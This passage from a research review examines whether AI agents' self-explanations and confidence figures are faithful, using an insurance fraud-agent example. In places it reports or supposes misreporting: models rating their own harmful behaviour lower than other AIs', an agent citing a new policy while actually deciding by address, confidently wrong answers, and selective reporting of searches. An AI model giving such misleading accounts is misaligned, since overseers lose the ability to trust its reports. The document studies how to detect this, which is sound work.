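| Claim amount | high | low | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Newness of the policy | medium | high | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Missing documents | high | medium | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Past claims | low | low | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.6, which gives claim A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 65%, so the regression predicts that the agent will choose A. The *revealed driver* is the factor that contributes most towards the predicted choice. Here, that factor is the claim amount. The newness of the policy has the largest coefficient, but in this pair it favours B.

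Even with exact coefficients, the percentage that the amount counted for can be calculated in several ways. The amount supplies 57% of the points in favour of A (1.2 of 2.1) and 33% of all points for and against A (1.2 of 3.6). Its coefficient is 18% of the sum of the coefficients (0.6 of 3.4).

### Reporting weights that nobody could guess

A model can describe its preferences correctly by guessing from what most people prefer, without any information about how it makes its own decisions. For example, most people prefer larger homes, so a model that reports this preference will usually be right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) prevented such guessing in *Self-Interpretability* by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have random preferences.

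The training data contained 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character compared options on five factors, using random weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data did not include these weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each factor.

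In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. A third experiment used 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models, so the choices reflected preferences the models already associated with those characters. The table shows the correlation between reported and revealed weights.

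| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in preferences, reported by the model that learned them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that common sense could not have produced the reports about trained-in preferences. The best correlation found in people is about 0.80, so the trained models came close to human accuracy.

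The third experiment is closest to the insurer's situation, because nobody has trained random preferences into the insurer's agent. But a model's existing preferences are likely to follow common sense, so the model might describe them correctly by guessing. The improvement after training shows that practice describing one set of decisions can help a model describe another, but it doesn't show where the accuracy comes from. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models examine their own processing, and they point out that learning a preference may also have taught the models to describe it.

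A model's reported weights can correlate highly with its true weights even if the reports show only whether each factor counts for or against an option. Suppose a model reports +50 for every factor that counts in favor and −50 for every factor that counts against. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, the correlation will be 0.87. If the model gets the direction right only 81% of the time, the correlation will be 0.54. However, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in those estimates make the reports look less accurate than they are.

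### Naming the most important factor

Agents often give one main reason instead of a weight for every factor. Freedman and Toni tested whether that reason is the right one in GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and two open models with 14 billion parameters, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated on four factors, such as efficacy and safety, and neither was better on all four. The researchers fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others.

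The regressions predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted every factor equally, so the models' choices followed fairly consistent weights. But the factor that a model named as most important matched the revealed driver in only 61.0% of cases. In fresh conversations, the researchers asked the models to score how decisive each factor was from 0 to 1. The top-scoring factor among those on which the options differed matched the driver in 61.3% of cases.

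The 61.0% match rate is low partly because, under the researchers' definition, the driver always supports the option that the regression predicted. When the model chose the other option, a factor that supported its actual choice could not match. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the rate among those choices would be 76%. But a model could also match the driver by luck, because the chosen option was usually better on only one or two factors. By a rough calculation, a model that named one of those factors at random would have matched about half the time.

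The models rarely gave absurd reasons. When Freedman and Toni replaced one of the drug factors with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Their numerical scores made less sense. In at least three of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, about 88% of the factors on which both options were equal got a positive score, averaging about 0.3. Such a factor cannot favour either option, so these scores seem to mix its general importance with its role in the choice. An agent that gives the claim amount a weight of 40% could be making the same mistake.

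### Is the regression a fair standard?

When the factor a model names differs from the one a regression identifies as most influential, the regression could be wrong. Freedman and Toni's regressions got about a fifth of the choices wrong. They also assume that each factor contributes separately, which is not true of an agent that flags a claim only when it is large and the policy is new.

Freedman and Toni tried two other ways of estimating the driver. One did not assume that a large difference on a factor counts exactly twice as much as a small one. The other used the model's past choices for each exact combination of differences, so it could capture cases where one factor's effect depends on another. The factor the model named matched the driver in 60.5% to 61.0% of cases with every method, and any two methods picked the same driver at least 93% of the time.

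Many mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. In the worked example, the claim amount contributes 1.2 and the missing documents 0.9, so an agent could reasonably name either. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions. Models named a factor other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest.

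In 314 cases where the named factor and the driver differed, they also hid one or the other from the model. Hiding the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and hiding the named factor changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models did not always make the same choice when asked again. Even so, when a model and the regression disagreed, the regression was usually the better guide to what would change the choice. These cases came from only three combinations of model and theme.

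### Changing a factor, or keeping only that factor

An insurer can avoid regression altogether by changing factors directly. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this in two ways. Let $M(x)$ be the model's decision on an input $x$, and let $y$ be its original decision. For each factor $f$, they made one input $x_{-f}$ in which only that factor had changed and another, $x_{+f}$, that kept the factor and removed the others. With $n$ runs of each, the scores are

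$$\text{necessity}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\bigr] \qquad \text{sufficiency}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\bigl[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\bigr]$$

The necessity score is the share of runs in which changing the factor changes the decision. The sufficiency score is the share of runs in which the factor alone preserves the decision. One score can be high while the other is low, as happens here for a large claim on a new policy.

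| The agent flags a claim if | Necessity of the amount | Sufficiency of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| the amount is large and the policy is new | 1 | 0 |
| the amount is large or the policy is new | 0 | 1 |

The researchers tested eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at each of four levels of reasoning effort as a separate model. The others were three Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 factors, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, they rated the risk of 100 prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice. The models had to list, in order, the three factors that had influenced them most, and the instructions told them to consider both necessity and sufficiency.

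| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| A factor left out was more necessary than one listed | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| A factor left out was more sufficient than one listed | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The last two rows make the lists look worse than they were, especially for advisers, because they compare the weakest of the three listed factors with the strongest of about 15 unlisted ones. Each score came from only three runs, so one of the 15 would often score higher by chance. As a set, the three listed factors had an average necessity of 0.584, against 0.561 for the three strongest unlisted factors, even though the researchers picked the unlisted ones for their high scores. The models' lists were therefore informative, but they left out factors that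 mattered about as much.

The necessity scores also depend on how much the input is changed. For advisers, Pawar and colleagues replaced each value with the most different one, such as the opposite end of an income scale. For the risk ratings, they normally deleted the passage. In a separate check, they swapped a passage for another example of the same risk, and the rating still changed in about three in ten runs. Part of a factor's measured necessity may therefore reflect the wording of the passage.

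GPT-5.4 left out fewer high-sufficiency factors as its reasoning effort increased, but it did not steadily improve at ranking its three factors.

| GPT-5.4's reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a more sufficient factor, advisers | 76% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Left out a more sufficient factor, risk ratings | 25% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Correlation of order with necessity, advisers | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.353 |
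| Correlation of order with sufficiency, advisers | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.498 |

Reasoning may also have changed the decisions, so the improvement did not necessarily come from better explanations. Choosing the right factors and ordering them are separate skills in other models too. On the adviser task, Claude Opus 4.6 left out stronger factors less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did, but Sonnet 5 ordered its three factors better.

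### Scores that change with the prompt

The weights an agent reports may also depend on the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied record matching, in which a model decides whether two database entries describe the same thing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B scored how much each field, such as a product's title or price, contributed to the decision. The researchers used three prompts: one asked for an immediate answer, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one included ten worked examples.

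They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between two prompts was 0.61 to 0.66 for GPT-5 but only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. A τ of 0.36 means that the rankings from two prompts agree on the order of about two-thirds of all pairs of fields, compared with half by chance.

If the scores are right, deleting the top-scoring fields should quickly ruin the model's ability to match records. Teofili and colleagues measured how much of that ability survived as they deleted more and more fields, so lower values are better. The average was 0.15 to 0.32 for the models' own scores, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for methods that alter fields and measure how the decision changes. This measure somewhat favours those methods, because they find important fields by a similar test, but the gap is large.

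Such methods are expensive because they require many calls to the model, so the researchers used the model's own scores to choose which fields to alter. The results were almost as good, at as little as a tenth of the cost. An insurer could likewise use its agent's stated weights to choose which factors to test first.

### Do explanations help predict the next decision?

The best case for self-explanations comes from a test of whether they are useful. If the fraud agent says that it flagged a claim because the policy was new, a reader should be better able to predict what it will do with a similar claim on an old policy. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, drawn from data on health, business and ethics. Five other models saw the tested model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to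 the second, once with its explanation and once without. The *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%. All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

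Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one example, a car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% on such moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

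An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 30–36% to 28–33%. Models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but other models' explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that the small advantage could come from introspection or from what models learned about themselves in training.

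Their test measures whether an explanation describes the model's criteria, not whether the explanation helped produce the answer. An explanation that a model writes after deciding can therefore score well.

### Knowledge of AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found even less sign of self-knowledge. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, running the leading models both with and without reasoning. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

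| The model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

When models were given the exact questions, a model's behaviour correlated at 0.24 with its own predictions and at 0.35 with other models' predictions about themselves. Models therefore seem to describe how AI assistants usually behave, which is less useful when models behave differently. On two tests of whether agents follow a policy, most of the predictable variation was specific to each model, but the models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22. The models saw only the start of each task, which made prediction harder.

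Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. From a description alone, models put their own rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. If the insurer asks its agent how much a claimant's address affects its decisions, the answer could be too low for the same reason. The leading models were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the data do not rule out a small improvement.

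Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. An insurer that trains its agent to report accurate weights, using an approach like that of Plunkett and colleagues, should therefore estimate the agent's weights again after training.

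### What would have changed the decision?

Instead of a weight, an agent can give a *counterfactual*, such as "I would not have flagged this claim if the amount had been below $8,000." The insurer can check this by running the claim again with an amount below $8,000. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested counterfactuals from seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models judged whether a person had a high income, whether a house was expensive and whether a patient had heart disease, based on two to four factors. The researchers collected each model's decision for every possible combination of factors, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

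When asked only for a change that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. This is like telling the handler that a claim would have been fine if it had been for one dollar on a 30-year-old policy, which is true but doesn't show which factor mattered.

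When asked for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Averaged over all models and tasks, they found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for why the models' counterfactuals failed. The decisions were stable, since 91.4% of one model's failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also measure the size of a change almost perfectly. But in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers never saw it try to predict its own decisions, and it referred instead to the decision boundary of some other model. Telling it to predict its own decisions raised its success rate only from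 21.4% to 23.3%.

A model's counterfactuals can also contradict the weights it gives. In Teofili and colleagues' experiments, the fields a model changed in its counterfactual were among the fields it scored highest only 1% to 45% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. An insurer that receives both kinds of explanation for one claim may have to test both.

### Why the verdicts differ

The same report can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the true weights of three factors are 50, 45 and 5, and a model reports 45, 50 and 5. The correlation is 0.98, but the wrong factor is ranked first. This report would score well on Plunkett and colleagues' measure but fail Freedman and Toni's. Similarly, an explanation that a new policy made a claim suspicious can help a reader predict the next decision, even if the agent cannot state how recent a policy must be to raise suspicion.

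The studies also differ in how much a model could guess. Plunkett and colleagues used random preferences that a model could not guess, so accurate reports had to come from something it had learned about those preferences. In ordinary decisions, models probably weigh many factors much as other models do, so a model can explain its decisions largely from general knowledge. That would explain why a model's own explanations were only slightly better than an outsider's. Explanations would also be least dependable when an agent has an unusual habit, such as treating a particular postcode as suspicious, which is what the insurer would most want to discover.

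None of these studies checked whether a factor that a model puts at 40% carries 40% of the weight, under any definition of weight. They tested rankings, correlations and predictions, all of which a model can get right even if its percentages are wrong.

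## How is confidence in an explanation itself measured?

Researchers either have a model rate its confidence in its explanation, or generate many versions of the explanation and compute a score from them. The model's own ratings are usually so high that they are of little use. Computed scores are more informative, but most of them measure whether the model gives consistent explanations or agrees with people, not whether the explanation matches what produced the decision.

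Suppose the insurance agent flags a theft claim as fraudulent with 85% confidence, giving the new policy as its reason. The 85% applies to the verdict, which an investigator can later check. It doesn't measure how likely it is that the new policy was the agent's real reason. If the agent actually reacted to the claimant's address and the claim is fraudulent, the verdict is right but the explanation is wrong. The reverse is true if the agent did react to the new policy but the customer is honest.

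Investigating the claimant would not show which of these happened inside the agent, so the insurer has no record of outcomes for calibrating confidence in explanations. Researchers instead measure one of three other properties. *Consistency* is whether the model gives the same explanation again, *coverage* is whether the explanation includes the reasons people consider relevant, and *faithfulness* is whether the explanation matches what produced the decision.

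### Asking the model and rewording the question

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared the two approaches on InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models answered 100 questions from each of five sets of maths word problems and common-sense questions. They explained each answer either by scoring the importance of every word in the question or by writing out steps.

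The models' average confidence in their explanations was 94.46%. In the paper's example, the question is how many peaches Steven has if Jake has 17, which is 11 fewer than Steven. The answer given, 28, is correct, but the explanation assigns 60% of the importance to "peaches" and 20% each to "Jake" and "Steven", leaving none for the two numbers. The stated confidence in this explanation is still 100%. The models had to give this confidence on the same line as the answer, so they may partly have been rating their answers, although the prompt included a note to rate the explanation.

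For the computed score, Tanneru and colleagues asked each question in ten different wordings, or five times in the same wording at a temperature of 1. They compared each new explanation with the original. For explanations that score words, the agreement over $N$ new explanations is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{m_i}{k}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of the $k$ most important words that have the same rank in new explanation $i$ as in the original. The researchers set $k$ to 3. Suppose the fraud agent's top three factors are the new policy, the amount and the missing documents, in that order. If two reworded prompts give the same list, a third swaps the last two factors and a fourth replaces the new policy with the address, the agreement is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅔)/4, or 0.75.

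For step-by-step explanations, a second language model judged whether steps from two explanations had the same meaning. Agreement is the share of all their steps that have a match in the other explanation. If two of the three steps in one explanation and three of the four in the other have a match, agreement is 5/7, or 0.71.

Question sets with higher agreement tended to have more faithful explanations. For explanations that score words, this is weak evidence because the faithfulness test was similar to the agreement score. That test replaced important words with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation ranked the synonyms in the same places. For step-by-step explanations, the test was more independent of the agreement score. It cut the reasoning short and checked how often the model already gave its final answer, which would suggest that the model did not need the remaining steps.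 The trend held in four of the five question sets. But each set supplied only one average, so the result does not show that agreement can identify the more faithful of two explanations for similar claims.

Agreement was also a poor indicator of whether the answer was correct. Tanneru and colleagues report higher agreement for correct answers, but only 4 of their 20 comparisons were statistically significant, all for InstructGPT.

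Newer models may rate their explanations more usefully. When Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations helped other models predict the next decision, they also asked the explaining models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The ratings did not predict whether the answer was correct, but explanations with higher ratings improved the predictions more. This pattern was consistent among the leading proprietary models and absent among smaller open ones. Models rarely chose "low", so the results for that level are imprecise.

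### Comparing the structure of the reasoning

Two explanations can use similar sentences but connect them differently. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore turned each explanation into a graph. The model listed the sub-questions it needed to answer, answered them and linked them into a path from the question to the final answer. It did this ten times per question, and the distance between each pair of graphs was the amount of editing needed to turn one into the other. Replacing a step with one of similar meaning added little to the distance, while deleting a distinctive step added a lot. The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances.

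This score measures consistency, but it can give odd results because it uses the variance of the distances between explanations rather than their average. If three explanations are all 0.8 apart, the variance is 0, the same as for three identical explanations. If two are identical and the third is 0.8 from both, the variance is 0.14, so the score rates this set as less certain than the one in which all three differ.

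Da and colleagues tested the score on five models and three question sets, again measuring faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short. A good uncertainty score should correlate negatively with faithfulness. The correlations ranged from −0.43 to +0.12 in the main results, which cover two of the question sets. Even a correlation of −0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation in faithfulness. The score did better than Tanneru and colleagues' agreement between steps in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set. The method also asks the model to construct a new chain of sub-questions, which may differ from what it did when it first answered.

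### A guarantee about the reasons people give

Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They use *conformal prediction*, a method that sets a threshold on past cases so that the average error on new cases stays below a chosen limit. The model scores each word of a medical question from 0 to 1, and the explanation consists of every word above the threshold. Human annotators have marked the words they consider essential in $n$ past questions. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average share of those words that the explanation misses when the threshold is $1-\lambda$. For a chosen limit $\alpha$, the method uses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

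$$\hat R(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

Explanations of new questions will then contain, on average, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the words that annotators would mark. For example, an insurer could have investigators mark the relevant factors in 200 past claims and set $\alpha$ to 0.2. It would choose the highest threshold at which explanations miss an average of at most 19.6% of the marked factors in those claims. It could then expect explanations of new claims to include, on average, at least 80% of the factors that investigators would mark.

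The guarantee holds however bad the model's scores are, because poor scores lead to longer explanations. With useless scores, an explanation might have to list nearly every factor. The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the past ones, and it applies to the average, not to each explanation. Li and Huai tested limits of 0.45 and 0.8, which guarantee only 55% and 20% of the marked words. At the 0.45 limit, explanations averaged about three words with one model on one question set.

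The guarantee concerns coverage and doesn't ensure that the explanation is faithful to how the agent decided. If the fraud agent bases its decision on the address, but investigators never mark the address as relevant, the explanation can meet the guarantee without mentioning the address.

### Beating a random explanation

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests whether the words an explanation identifies affect the model's output more than randomly chosen words do. In its example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and the explanation identifies "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the important words. The score is 0.72 with only those two words and 0.50 with no text. The two words therefore preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the full text's increase over the no-text score.

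That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because other words might preserve just as much. The researchers therefore repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of two words. If the explanation does better than 46 of them, its *win rate* is 92%. An insurer could keep only the factors its agent cites and compare the result with the results for random sets of the same size.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. The explanations came from two methods that rank words using a model's internal values, and the models did not write them. When the researchers deleted the remaining words, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, meaning the explanations did worse than random ones. Six of the 18 were within three percentage points of 50%, barely distinguishable from chance.

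The result also depended on whether the researchers deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other examples. For one Llama model on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. In 5 of 28 comparisons, this choice determined whether the win rate was above 55%, the researchers' threshold for evidence of faithfulness. They recommend running both versions and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

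The study found no correlation between win rates and how well the explanations matched words that people had marked, although it could have missed a weak one. This is a reason not to treat Li and Huai's coverage guarantee as evidence of faithfulness.

The table applies all four measures to an agent that decides by the address but always cites the new policy.

| Measure | Property | Likely result for this agent |
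|---|---|---|
| Agreement across rewordings | consistency | high agreement |
| Variance between reasoning graphs | consistency | low uncertainty |
| Conformal guarantee | coverage | met, if investigators consider a new policy relevant |
| Comparison with random factors | faithfulness | low win rate |

Only the comparison with random factors would expose a flaw in the explanation. But like the tests of individual factors, it measures how the agent behaves when inputs change and does not show the mechanism inside the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests do not suit explanations that models write themselves, partly because a model's output varies between runs and with the wording of the prompt, so a single run is not definitive evidence.

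In a preliminary extension, Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from the written reasoning of three unnamed leading models to measure how much the answers depended on it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of maths problems, the model that solved 93% scored 0.86 for dependence, while one that solved 95% scored 0.01. A model can therefore be right nearly every time even when its answers barely depend on the reasoning it writes.

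### Explaining another system's decisions

When a separate scoring program makes a decision and the agent only explains it, the agent needs some account of how the program works. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides one by training a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. The tree learns from examples of a system's behaviour to imitate its *policy*, the rule that selects an action in each situation. For each decision, software lists the tests that led to the tree's action, and a language model turns the list into an explanation.

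In a simulated search-and-rescue task, some agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. The researchers picked 20 moments when the next move fit either exploring or rescuing. GPT-4 identified the exploring strategy in 90% of cases when it was given the tree's tests. It never did when it was given examples of past behaviour instead, or neither, because it assumed that the agents were trying to rescue people as soon as possible. A language model explaining the insurer's scoring program could similarly assume that the program follows sensible fraud rules.

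The explanation can only be as faithful to the original policy as the tree is. The trees chose the same action as the policy in 83% to 100% of search-and-rescue decisions, 78% of decisions in the game Pacman and 75% in a navigation task called BabyAI. The system explains a decision only when the tree and the policy agree, so it would leave about a quarter of BabyAI decisions unexplained.

A tree can match the policy's action without matching its reasons. BabyAI has three possible actions, so a tree that had learned the policy's real rule for 62.5% of decisions and guessed on the rest would still match the policy on 75% of decisions, and its explanations for one in six of those matches would give the wrong reasons. The language model can then add errors when it interprets the tree's tests. When an exploring agent was still several moves from its destination, GPT-4 usually identified the strategy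 but named the right destination in only 25% of cases.

Readers did not reliably catch such errors. In a study with 29 participants, the explanations helped people predict the agent's next move, but the errors they reported were not significantly related to the actual errors. A handler's confidence in an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

### Testing an explainer against exact answers

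A language model that misunderstands a situation cannot reliably explain why one action was better than another. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests this understanding on seven small simulated problems, such as crossing a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. A *model checker*, a program that analyses every possible state of a system, calculates the exact chance of success after each action. The researchers then ask a language model which action is best or worst, which of two states is safer, or whether success is still possible, and software grades the answers.

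On questions chosen to be difficult, Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B 70% and the small Gemma 3 1B 43%, compared with 51% for random answers. Scores varied widely between problems, with Qwen3.5 scoring 99% on the river crossing but only 59% on a scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%.

Gross and Spieker call passing such tests necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation. The questions are about the best action, whereas a faithful explanation must describe why the system chose its action, even if that action was bad. The condition may also be too strict for explainers that receive a decision tree's tests, since they could report the rule correctly even if they could not evaluate whether it was a good one. The condition applies more clearly to explanations that describe an action as safer or more likely to succeed.

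### Claims that go beyond the evidence

An agent may also explain events in the world, such as why a customer filed a claim late. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, audited 14,922 such explanations. Three models received data from students' phones and wearable devices and explained days on which a student had slept less, moved less or felt worse than usual. The data showed the change but often not its cause. The researchers counted how often an explanation went beyond what the data supported, which they call *epistemic overreach*.

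Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with the data and answered 16 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it named an unsupported cause or inferred a psychological state. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so lower is better. An open prompt asked what might have caused the change, while a restricted prompt told the model to keep to the data and acknowledge gaps.

| Dataset and prompt | GPT-5-nano | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
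|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, open | 0.214 | 0.170 | 0.121 |
| StudentLife, restricted | 0.080 | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| GLOBEM, open | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.054 |
| GLOBEM, restricted | 0.080 | 0.127 | 0.042 |
| CollegeExperience, open | 0.200 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| CollegeExperience, restricted | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.060 |

A score of 0.2 means that an explanation overreached on about three of the 16 questions. Four of the questions concerned timing errors, which the models almost never made, so the scores are lower than they would be on the other twelve alone. Unsupported claims about causes were the most common problem. With the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to 30% to 39% of the questions about causes, depending on the dataset.

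Giving the models more data did not reliably raise their scores. In StudentLife, the average score with the open prompt stayed at about 0.17 when the researchers added phone use and then class schedules and deadlines. In the other two datasets, the average fell once the models had all the data, although GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly in all three datasets. A deadline makes stress a plausible explanation for a bad night without showing that stress caused it. An insurance agent with access to a customer's payment history could similarly blame a late claim on money troubles that nothing in the file confirms.

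Zhu and colleagues point out that even cautious wording such as "may suggest stress" goes too far if the data contain no sign of stress. The restricted prompt reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfident wording.

The scores depend on Claude's judgement, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how often it matched a human reviewer's. Two of them independently reviewed 100 explanations and agreed on 86% of the individual questions. But most answers were "no", and if the reviewers answered "yes" about as often as Claude did, they would have agreed on nearly 80% by chance. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach.

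## How can a reader test an agent's confidence figure?

To test an agent's confidence figure, a reader needs evidence besides the agent's own report, such as a log of its tool calls, the later outcomes of its decisions or a way to run it again. In the insurance example, a claims handler with the log can quickly check whether the agent found 17 frauds among 20 past claims, but checking whether the decisions it gives 85% confidence are right 85% of the time takes much longer.

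| Question | Test | What the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Find the search result and recount the frauds | A log that the agent cannot alter |
| Relevance | Repeat the count with other reasonable groups of claims | The claims database |
| Calibration | Compare stated confidence with what investigators found | A few hundred investigated claims |
| Faithfulness | Change the count and see whether the decision changes | A way to rerun the agent |

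### Provenance: following the figure to a record

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez argues that every claim needs a *receipt*, a link that another person can follow to a stored file without access to the model. The fraud agent would give the handler a receipt by listing the twenty claim numbers and the line in each file that records the outcome. A citation to "the claims database" alone would not establish where the figure came from.

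Sánchez tested six agents on 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents, three times each. When the agents had to search the whole collection, they gave a confidence of 80 or more to 120 of the 167 wrong answers that came with a figure. The paper's combined results for the six agents do not support the stronger claim in its introduction, which describes a model that "states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong".

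| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 25 | 4% |
| 60–79 | 39 | 41% |
| 80–89 | 95 | 64% |
| 90–100 | 564 | 85% |

Confidence partly separated right answers from wrong ones. But 78% of the answers fell in the top confidence band, including 86 wrong ones, and a reader would need to check the evidence to find them.

An execution record makes such checks possible. It stores the documents, tool results and claims from a run, and the steps that connect them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these connections by how they enter the record. The software that runs the agent can log that a search returned twenty particular files. A person or another model can judge afterwards that those files support the 85%. The agent can also declare that it relied on them, which is the weakest kind of evidence.

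The software can also sign a receipt for each tool call, as *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes. Each receipt records the tool, the number of results and a fingerprint of the input and output. If the agent claims it found twenty matching files but the receipt lists fourteen, a program can detect the mismatch. It can also detect when the agent claims a search it never ran.

A genuine receipt can still belong to a different claim or run, so *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each statement to the exact source text and to the steps that produced it. If an agent ran five searches and reported only the one that found the most frauds, the receipt for that search would still be valid. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) guards against this selective reporting by requiring a fixed list of all runs, so that an auditor can see which ones are missing.

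Even if a figure matches the stored record exactly, that shows only that the agent copied it correctly. Sánchez linked 420 numbers in his paper to stored results, and a program confirmed every link. But the software that graded the answers had marked some correct answers wrong, for example because a date was in a different format. After a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%.

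### Relevance: counting a different group

The handler can test relevance by repeating the count with other groups that include the new claim. For example, if the new claim has a police report, she can also count large claims with a police report on policies of any age.

| Past claims counted | Frauds | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
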